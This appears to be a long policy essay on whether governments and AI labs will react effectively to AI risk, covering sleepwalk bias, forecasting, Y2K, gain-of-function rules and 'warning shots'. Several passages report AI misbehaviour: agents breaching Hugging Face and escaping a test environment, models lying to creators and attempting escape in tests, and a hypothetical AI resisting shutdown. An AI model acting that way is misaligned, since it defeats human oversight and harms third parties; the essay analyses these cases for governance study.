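We can't tell from these statements whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In both games, every player prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so every player has a reason to call for restraint. We can tell the games apart only when a company is confident that its rivals have slowed down, because it would then slow down too in an assurance game but try to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's pledge isn't much of a test, because a company can admit evaluators without giving up its position in the race. Pauses that individual companies made after accidents aren't a test either, because those companies had reasons to stop whatever their rivals did.

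Evaluators could still make a later agreement more credible by confirming that each company was keeping to the agreed pace, so that companies relied less on their competitors' word. They would have to report on compliance without revealing trade secrets, a problem weapons inspectors also face. Governments might also have to exempt the agreement from competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

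An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave other frontier developers free to continue. Rendall and colleagues report that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Alexandr Wang, who helped to write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in an essay in November. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path". The essay, as VOA describes it, called for a different kind of technology but did not commit Meta to slow down if its competitors did.

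## Do forecasts underestimate how people react to danger?

In an assurance game, governments hold back only if they take the shared danger seriously. Anyone who forecasts an AI disaster therefore has to guess how people will react to the danger. The researcher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster. He called this tendency sleepwalk bias, because such forecasts assume that people will sleepwalk into the disaster.

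Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a violent revolution. Later forecasters expected environmental disasters, resource shortages, and widespread computer failures at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it.

### Two possible causes

Schubert proposes that forecasters underestimate reactions to danger partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. An AI forecaster can chart the growth of computing power, but she has no comparable chart of what a legislature will do after its first serious scare. If she assumes the legislature will act as it does today, she will expect both powerful AI and a feeble response, but the feeble response will come from her assumption rather than from evidence about legislatures.

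The other cause is that people mix up predictions with warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on, while a warning is what they think will happen unless somebody acts. "The dam will burst this winter" could be either. Schubert suggests that people may have reason to prefer the prediction, because everyone expects a cracked dam to be dealt with, and a warning about what would happen otherwise is not very alarming. A flat prediction of disaster is more likely to get the dam repaired, but the repair makes the prediction wrong.

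Schubert regards the bias as one reason to worry less about existential risk, but one that other considerations could outweigh. People who study such risks may have already corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warns against relaxing because of his argument, since an optimistic forecast can also turn out wrong if it makes people careless.

In a later addition to the post, he listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

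- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is uncertain or hard to observe, which he thinks may be true of AGI.
- People can see it, but it isn't salient enough to override more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free riding gets in the way of a joint response.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Many AI pessimists expect all five conditions to hold. Schubert also guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. Suppose forecasters always put the chance of sleepwalking at 50 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent for slow, visible dangers and 70 percent for fast, hidden ones. If 80 percent of dangers are slow and visible, people sleepwalk into 22 percent of all dangers. The forecasters are far too pessimistic on average, but too optimistic about the fast, hidden dangers. So even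 if sleepwalk bias is common, it might not affect forecasts about AI.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* looks more closely at what happens when decision-makers respond to a forecast. Suppose that a disaster has an 80 percent chance of happening if nobody reacts, and that a published forecast, f, leads people to cut that risk by the fraction 0.75f. The risk after publication is:

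0.8 × (1 − 0.75f) = 0.8 − 0.6f

A forecaster who publishes 80 percent alarms people enough to bring the risk down to 32 percent. If she publishes 32 percent instead, they do less and the risk is about 61 percent. If she publishes a reassuring 10 percent, the risk is 74 percent. The only forecast that stays true is the one that equals the risk it leads to:

f = 0.8 − 0.6f, so f = 0.5

A reader of the post pointed out that such a forecast must exist if the risk changes smoothly with the published forecast. It may not exist if people react abruptly. Suppose the risk is 80 percent if ministers do nothing, and they ignore any forecast below 60 percent but cut the risk to 20 percent once a forecast reaches that level. Any forecast below 60 percent is then too low and any other is too high, so no forecast can be right.

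The 50 percent answer also depends on a strong, timely and well-aimed reaction. The table shows how the answer changes if the reaction is worse.

| Reaction to a forecast f | Average cut in the risk | Forecast that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and on time | 0.75f | 50% |
| Weak | 0.25f | 67% |
| Strong, but with only a one-in-three chance of being on time | 0.25f | 67% |
| Aimed at the wrong problem | None | 80% |
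| Harmful, raising the risk by the fraction 0.2f | −0.2f | 95% |

A reaction could be harmful if, for instance, a forecast convinced a government that superintelligence was within reach and the government started a race to build it.

People who agree that forecasts should allow for a reaction can still disagree about how good the reaction will be, which is largely a judgment about how competently AI will be governed. Someone who expects a weak response isn't making the mistake Schubert describes if she has evidence for that expectation.

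The blog post recommends conditional forecasts, such as "80 percent if nobody acts, 20 percent with strict regulation." These aren't self-defeating, because they give the risk under each response. The post suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. If so, someone who puts the risk at 80 percent may be estimating the risk without regulation, and may still think well of regulators.

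### Barnett on the "assumption of an inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett made this criticism of the AI safety community in November 2023. In his view, many stories about AI risk assumed that humanity would either miss the danger until too late or do little about it. He thought this assumption made more sense when people such as Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that took over within weeks or hours.

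One of his examples was Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative history. In the 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. No major law follows, and the incident is forgotten a week later. A chatbot tries to found a cult that will free it from its data center, and a medical AI resists being shut down until people destroy the whole facility. News of such incidents is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s."

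Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more after one, but that they would be much more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, members of Congress gave OpenAI until August 24 to answer their questions. This supports his view, though asking questions is a much weaker response than passing a law.

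People in Hobbhahn's scenario also pay more attention to the danger than Barnett's example suggests. The public demands regulation of AI companies, much as it demanded regulation of banks after 2008. Governments then pass laws that achieve almost nothing, because AI is hard to define, regulators have close ties to the companies, and officials fear losing tax revenue. His pessimism is therefore partly about whether the response will work, and pointing out that people will be frightened doesn't address that concern.

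Barnett thought that events in 2023 had already proved the assumption false. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organized an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. He gave three reasons to expect more of the same:

- People think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts.
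- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate its dangers and study them.
- Not being killed by AI is something that people naturally care about.

The second reason is a forecast about the technology, and anyone who expects a sudden jump will reject it. The third explains why people would want protection but doesn't show whether governments could provide it.

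Barnett also estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulated world or use a second model as a lie detector. He raised the range to 75 to 94 percent if transformative AI, which is close to what powerful AI means here, arrived before 2035. So Barnett expects more from governments if powerful AI arrives, because the danger would be harder to ignore.

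Yet he didn't claim that these methods would be foolproof, and one commenter bet that the rules would come but expected deception to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. Another said the measures of 2023 had impressed him only slightly, because little short of a complete halt would reduce his alarm. He guessed that people disagreed about humanity's competence mainly because they disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe, and so about how strong a response was needed.

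Barnett himself worried that governments would rush through badly designed rules. He cited the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works even when the copying itself was lawful. Some critics say that the law discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure. This worry is in tension with his prediction elsewhere in the essay that governments would adopt roughly the rules that AI safety researchers would write. His evidence from 2023 is much stronger support for the view that AI will get governments' attention than for the view that they will choose good rules. Their attention can also fade. For example, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

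### Who produced the reaction of 2023?

Several readers replied that AI safety advocates had worked hard for the measures of 2023, and that governments might have done much less without that work. These readers concluded that the advocates should work even harder, whereas Barnett wanted them to focus on problems that society was unlikely to solve by itself.

One commenter proposed China as a test, since worries about human extinction had less influence there. China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to check their training data and test their models' answers. The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act before those worries were widespread. But the commenter accepted that advocates had clearly influenced important parts of Biden's order.

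China's rules are good evidence that a government will regulate AI without pressure from this group of advocates, but weaker evidence that it will deal with the dangers they fear. The government acted early because AI threatened its existing control of information. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the generative AI rules were mainly meant to stop public models from producing content that violates China's extensive information controls. Developers have to register their models and ask them thousands of questions before release, on subjects that include "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination.

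Chinese interest in other dangers has grown since then. In July 2024 a major Communist Party policy document called for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought this potentially significant, but it was unclear which dangers the leadership had in mind or what it would do about them. China was also pushing hard to catch up with the United States. If the leadership now worries about loss of control, the registration and testing system could help guard against it, though the tests would have to be very different.

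The part that advocates played in 2023 is consistent with Schubert's argument, because their work is one of the reactions that forecasters may underestimate. But it weakens the case for treating his argument as a reason to stop advocating, since the reaction would then be smaller.

### Averted disasters and false alarms

Readers of Schubert's post responded with cases in which people did sleepwalk. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but many of its lifeboats left with empty seats. Financial authorities failed to prevent the crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had only claimed people sleepwalk less often than forecasters expect. That claim is about averages, so a few examples of disasters or averted disasters are not enough to test it.

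One reader said the proper test would use a representative sample of warnings, which would be hard to assemble. People can easily think of examples on either side. The same reader counted climate change as a disaster that arrived despite the warnings, but another questioned whether it had arrived yet. Other readers mentioned the collapse of major fisheries, which people saw coming and didn't stop.

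Averted disasters are also hard to tell apart from false alarms, because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. A reader quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claims that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, and cites overpopulation, nuclear war and the end of oil. Another reader replied that the list looked like a collection of media scares and asked how many of the disasters had ever been on the way.

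### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a good case for examining this ambiguity because some countries and organizations prepared far more than others. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The New York Review of Books explained that a company whose programs ran well had little reason to change them until the end of the century approached. Preparations cost about $300 billion worldwide, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. When the date came, little happened that was worse than a few satellites blinking on and off and some trains stopping for several minutes, according to Scientific American.

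Russia, China and small African countries spent little on preparing for the Y2K bug and had few problems, as The Irish Times noted in *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. If preparation had prevented a catastrophe elsewhere, these places should have suffered. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that big computer projects usually run late and miss things, so it was hard to believe that every organization in the developed world had finished this one on time. Perhaps the bug had been less dangerous than people feared.

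Defenders of the work reply that low spenders were a poor control group. The Conversation points out that suppliers sent corrected software all over the world, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Similarly, a few unvaccinated children may stay healthy because everyone around them is immune.

Experts also misjudged how other countries would cope with the Y2K bug. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, gives two explanations. The first is that the experts may have underestimated how hard many countries worked in the final months and how much help they got from those that had started earlier, which would be sleepwalk bias. The second, from US deputy defense secretary John Hamre, is that Pentagon analysts had perhaps assumed that business practices abroad resembled American ones. If other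 countries relied less on vulnerable computers, the analysts had exaggerated the danger itself.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) judged most of the Y2K spending unproductive or at least misdirected. In *Y2K*, he later explained why people still disagree. Programmers in large organizations had found and fixed many bugs, so they remembered a huge effort that worked. Small businesses and schools had often waited for something to break and then repaired it, which was usually good enough.

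Most likely, the faults were real and some large systems needed the work, but much of the money went on problems people could have fixed afterwards. If so, Schubert is right that people reacted, but they prevented a smaller catastrophe than his example requires. Governments and companies can evidently mobilize against a technical danger, but they may do too much in one place when they don't know where the danger is.

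Y2K was also unusually easy to respond to. Everyone knew the deadline to the minute, programmers understood the fault, and a company that left its software broken gained no advantage over its rivals. Hardly any of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking applied. Waiting for AI to fail and then repairing it would be a terrible policy if, as Yudkowsky believes, the first serious failure kills everyone.

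### How to measure sleepwalk bias

Researchers could measure the bias by collecting warnings before looking at what happened. They might draw a random sample of all the disaster forecasts in a fixed set of newspapers, scientific reports and government documents from 1970 to 2000, so that famous cases didn't dominate. People who didn't know the outcomes would record each forecast's probability and deadline, and whether it assumed that nobody would act.

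The researchers would then need to separate mistakes about the danger from mistakes about how people would react. Suppose that forecasters gave the disasters an average probability of 60 percent, or 70 percent if nobody acted, but only 30 percent of the disasters happened. Suppose also that evidence from places that did nothing suggests that 50 percent would have happened if nobody had reacted. The forecasters expected people to cut the risk by a seventh, from 70 percent to 60, but people cut it by two-fifths, from 50 percent to 30.

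Had the forecasters been right about the danger and wrong only about the reaction, they would have predicted about 43 percent:

0.5 × 60/70 ≈ 0.43

So about 17 points of their 30-point error came from exaggerating the danger and 13 from sleepwalk bias. A researcher who compared only the 60 percent figure with the 30 percent figure would have attributed the whole error to sleepwalk bias.

The hardest part would be estimating what would have happened without a reaction, because unprepared places often benefit from other people's work, as they did with Y2K. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking today's forecasters for conditional predictions about AI, such as the chance that a particular country will pass a certain law within a year of a specified kind of accident. These predictions would directly test whether forecasters expect too little of governments.

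The past cases would be most useful if researchers sorted them by Schubert's conditions, because the average for floods and software bugs may be a poor guide to a fast, hidden danger that rivals have reasons to ignore. But few past dangers are likely to fit that description, and none caused human extinction, so the estimate would be least certain for the disasters that AI pessimists fear most.

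## Would an AI disaster or near miss lead to effective action?

Barnett expects governments to do more about AI as its dangers become harder to ignore. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the dangers might never become that obvious, because there would be "no fire alarm" for AGI. Grace (2021) takes this to mean that no development in AI will make the problem so clear that everyone knows it is acceptable to be alarmed, and knows that everyone else knows it too.

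Yudkowsky's analogy comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reported it 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people don't want to look panicky, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

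Yudkowsky thought the signs of AGI would be like the smoke, because experts could always dispute them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. People outside the leading project usually know even less. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that outsiders would see little until the end, just as most of the world first learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

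AI has turned out to be much more visible than that. Companies sell it to the public, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the industry to pace itself. Worrying about AGI is no longer embarrassing, although no single event made it acceptable. People came to worry about climate change and the ozone hole in the same gradual way.

But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. The short explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, which would count as an alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but experts still disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

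Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear warning sign would help. His "law of continued failure" is that a government that has neglected an obvious problem has too many faults for one shock to correct. The response to COVID-19 is one test of this claim.

### Soares on COVID-19 as practice for AI

In early 2021 Soares advised people to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, because he saw it as a practice run for AI. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) describes the result. His main example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Soares thought a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars should have been warning enough.

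He also thought a ban should be easy, since governments often pay for the research and, in his view, only a few scientists really wanted it. Yet by October 2022, he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He saw little reason to think governments would do better after an AI accident, because companies have far more money at stake in AI and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

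Kokotajlo replied that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, and that COVID-19 was only one example. He suggested there might still be a 10 percent chance of getting the government to behave sensibly about AGI. Another reader thought governments had already done something harder by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which states have much stronger reasons to want.

Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked at past bans and found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Manufacturers could give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for example, because they had good replacements. This supports Soares's pessimism about AI, because many people want AI, but it makes the failure to ban gain-of-function research more puzzling.

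Officials may have seen no warning about laboratories because they believed the virus had spread from animals. Rob Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting to improve vaccine production, which would protect people from a virus of any origin. It is also unclear how hard the campaigners had tried. One reader had heard of no project against gain-of-function research in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Soares was addressing.

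### What the United States did about gain-of-function research

Before COVID-19, near misses led the US government to restrict gain-of-function research within months. After accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding in October 2014 for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. But funding resumed under a 2017 framework that sent the riskiest proposals to a review panel. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

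After the pandemic, a 2021 Senate bill to make the pause permanent stalled. The Biden administration issued a new framework in 2024, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy by early September, and in July the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended funding for 40 projects. They included studies of bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost no research on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long criticized gain-of-function research, accused the officials who manage virology grants of failing to report the dangerous projects.

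The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the promised policy, came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's protection, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers who fail to recognize and report banned work can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition in his statement. But the ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law.

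Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, largely welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Others objected to its breadth. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, but this one can apply to any biological agent, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both commented in an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which also reports that the 40 projects remain suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

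Soares's "approximately nothing" is no longer true of the United States, though the ban is far from the global one he had in mind. The ban also came more than six years after the pandemic began, and a response to AI that took as long would come too late if powerful AI were three years away. The choice of projects reflects worse on the institutions than the delay does, because a short deadline doesn't explain why NIH suspended tuberculosis studies and let most of the virology continue.

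Preparation for the next pandemic has been patchy as well. Congress dropped about $30 billion for it from President Biden's Build Back Better plan, parts of which became law in 2022. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, a former senior health official from the Trump administration says more laboratories now do gain-of-function research. The health department says the country "remains fully equipped to respond", citing its work on Ebola and on a hantavirus outbreak aboard a cruise ship. Neither virus spreads between people as easily as the one that causes COVID-19, so these outbreaks were a weak test of that readiness.

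### Christiano on what would follow agreement

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares some of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects no strong consensus about catastrophic risk from AI until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". In 2019 he thought there were about even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, but COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He adds that countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were unambiguous and they had much less to gain by cheating than they would with AI.

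Yet Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond if an AI developer secretly tried to take over the world. This is plausible, since governments have always had to defend themselves against people who want to overthrow them, and a company planning a coup is more familiar to them than a model with the wrong goals. If he is right, the reaction to an incident will depend on the kind of danger it reveals as well as the harm it does.

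### When disasters change the law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments act on a problem at one time and ignore it at another. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and public opinion change what is politically possible. These three processes are largely independent. A major reform becomes likely only when they come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window may soon close, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

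This describes gain-of-function policy fairly well. The pandemic drew attention to the problem in 2020, and critics of the research already had proposals. But the strictest policy followed an election that put some of those critics in charge of health agencies. According to Yudkowsky, Japan's monetary policy also changed after an election.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Americans responded to oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. It must also affect a particular area or group, and the public and officials must learn of it at about the same time.

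The clearest success was the response to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of this one. Earthquakes also led to reforms, because an organized community of scientists and engineers used each one to argue for better preparation. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from it.

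The proposal that advocates have ready may not fit the disaster well. In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where an FDA reviewer had held up its approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill that grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. The scandal revived the bill, and the 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. That requirement is still part of the expensive approval process that Fresenius faced with Omegaven.

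Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl and with banking after 2008. But it warns that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. After an AI accident, they might likewise agree quickly to report incidents but take years to agree on limits for the technology.

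### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

A 2026 post on LessWrong lists eight criteria a warning shot should meet to produce effective action against superintelligence. The post shares MIRI's view that developers should stop advancing general AI immediately, so it sets a high standard for effective action. The table applies its criteria to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

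| Criterion | What it requires | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Met: it happened |
| Timely | People still have time to prevent something worse | Met, unless powerful AI is very close |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Weak: most people noticed no effect on their lives |
| Sudden | The effects come within a short time | Met: the attack lasted three days |
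| Unexpected | People see something they had thought implausible | Partly met: it surprised OpenAI's managers, but researchers had warned of such escapes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused the event | Met: OpenAI confirmed its agents' role |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Mixed: members of Congress were alarmed, but the president still opposed new guardrails |
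| Response available | A workable proposal has well-placed supporters | Partly met: proposals covered reporting and outside evaluators more than limits on development |

The breach would have made a stronger impression if it had cut off electricity or hurt someone. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the southeastern United States, which caused shortages and panic buying. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were technically more sophisticated, but people outside the security community soon forgot them. The post concludes from these cases that disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication.

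An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could therefore make a strong impression, and investigators might show fairly easily that AI was involved. But people are getting used to cyberattacks, so each one surprises them less. The post also predicts that much of the reaction would go into using AI for defense.

A pandemic that began with AI's help would be sudden, shocking and impossible to ignore, but people might never learn that AI had played a part. An engineered virus might carry no sign of how its makers designed it. The AI company might not have kept the conversations in which its model helped the makers, or might prefer to hide the evidence. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to deal with AI while AI developers carried on working.

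Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash against AI developers. An estimated 80,000 US personnel already use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to military intelligence and targeting. The public sees little of this, and officers who see it working tend to want more. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would be more shocking, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer instead of AI developers. Armies also have a strong argument for armed robots, because they can lose robots instead of soldiers.

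The paper concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response. But history suggests that governments can act after incidents that don't meet its criteria. The Oil Pollution Act followed public anger at Exxon, yet it didn't try to stop oil shipping, and most Americans kept driving. An AI incident that failed the paper's backlash test could still lead to useful rules on testing or reporting.

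### Three ways a reaction can fail

The simplest way for a warning to fail is for people not to react to it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people used to expect the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and humanity has responded with "a collective shrug". Advocates might overcome this with clearer evidence or a more vivid demonstration.

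People may also react strongly but aim at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the US invasion of Iraq, whose government was largely unrelated to the September 11 attacks. Some officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an opportunity. The suspension of tuberculosis research is a less dramatic example. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted in reply to Soares that people would explain away an AI accident by saying the company's chief executive was evil. After the Hugging Face breach, officials could similarly decide that OpenAI only needed a more secure test environment. It did need one, but better isolation wouldn't explain why its agents had attacked another company, or stop a more capable model from finding a new way out.

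A third possibility is that the warning speeds up AI development. Jacob Cannell, another reader of Soares's post, pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilard recruited Albert Einstein to warn the US government about nuclear weapons, and the government responded by building them. An AI-assisted pandemic could have a similar effect if developers argued that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against the next one. More vivid evidence would not prevent this and might make it worse, since a frightening demonstration of what AI can do also makes it more attractive to governments. Advocates would need to convince governments that getting the technology first wouldn't let them control it, and that rivals would hold back too.

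These failures need different remedies, so it isn't enough to ask whether people will "wake up". Schubert's argument about sleepwalking mostly concerns the first.

### Does more capable AI make useful warnings more likely?

More capable AI can do more damage and act with less supervision, so it will probably cause more incidents. In 2022 two readers of Soares's post estimated whether such incidents would help. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent. He gave an 80 percent chance that one would shift resources to safety, and a 70 percent chance that the shift would be enough. Multiplying these gives less than 6 percent. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought at least one warning shot was 75 percent likely but was much less hopeful about its effect:

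0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The second number is his estimate of the chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan, and the third is the chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out. The last is the chance that the plan would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the incidents of 2026 count as warning shots, they suggest that Lifland was closer on the first step.

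AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah replied that they had mainly hoped a warning shot would influence developers rather than governments. Developers can change how they work without a new law, and they can investigate accidents internally. But each developer still has to worry about competitors, as Anthropic showed when it retreated from its promise to pause.

Many incidents give governments and developers many chances to act. Suppose each one has a 10 percent chance of leading to effective action. The chance that at least one of ten incidents does so is 65 percent:

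1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If people get used to incidents, the chance that each one leads to effective action might halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The total chance would then be only about 19 percent after ten incidents, and further incidents would hardly raise it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this, with each escape attempt slightly more competent than the last and none of them treated as news. But a regulator who dismisses one breach as bad luck may find it harder to dismiss five, especially if they involve several companies.

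Some failures may also be impossible to recover from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because it wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any useful warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might then conclude that only weak systems misbehave. Christiano expects dangerous capabilities to appear less abruptly, with weaker systems doing slightly less impressive things first, which would give researchers something to study. But he thinks companies could build profitable products without solving the underlying problem, so early failures might not force them to solve it.

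If every incident has a probability p of prompting effective action and q of being an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that effective action comes first is:

p / (p + q)

With p at 10 percent and q at 1 percent, action comes first 91 percent of the time. If q rises to 10 percent because the systems are more powerful, the figure falls to 50 percent, and having more incidents no longer helps. Governments can improve the odds by raising p before an incident, for instance by training investigators and drafting rules they could pass quickly. Doubling p helps as much as halving q, and it doesn't require solving the technical problem of making AI safe.

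## What do wartime and emergency mobilizations show?

A mobilization rapidly redirects money, people and legal powers towards one urgent goal. Optimists about AI governance can point to past mobilizations in which governments achieved in a few years what had recently looked impossible. The table compares four: the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, the US response to COVID-19 in 2020, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. COVID-19 has two rows because testing and vaccines went so differently.

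| Case | Danger known | Danger salient | Main action | Powers and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war production | September 1939 | Fall of France in 1940, Pearl Harbor in December 1941 | Car production ended February 1942, one effective authority from May 1943 | Compulsory orders, control of materials, a war costing $304 billion | Over 300,000 aircraft, more than enough by 1944 |
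| Manhattan Project | October 1939 | To a few officials, by late 1941 | Full approval December 1942, first test July 1945 | Secret funding of $2.2 billion | Bombs by August 1945, though Germany was nowhere near one |
| COVID-19 testing | January 2020 | January to March 2020 | Faulty kits in early February, rules relaxed February 29 | Emergency powers that at first slowed laboratories down | Too few tests to find the early spread |
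| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 | March 2020 | Program launched May 15, first shots December 14 | Priority contracts, $13 billion by the end of 2020 | Very effective vaccines, but fewer doses than planned |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1985 | Treaty signed 1987, rich countries' phase-out by 1996 | Trade restrictions, a fund for poorer countries | Ozone layer slowly recovering |

### How American factories converted to war

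In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and troops on maneuvers used broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* counts four agencies that tried to organize war production before Pearl Harbor, all of which failed. One had no leader and no authority. Its successor had no control over civilian goods, which manufacturers preferred to make.

The sharpest dispute was about cars. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who was in charge of prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in car production because carmakers were using up steel. A rival agency staffed by industrialists objected, and President Roosevelt transferred Henderson's power over such cuts to that agency. According to the historian Tassava, executives in many industries resisted converting to war production because they feared losing customers to competitors who didn't convert. AI developers have the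 same problem if they slow down alone, and an order that covers every company removes it.

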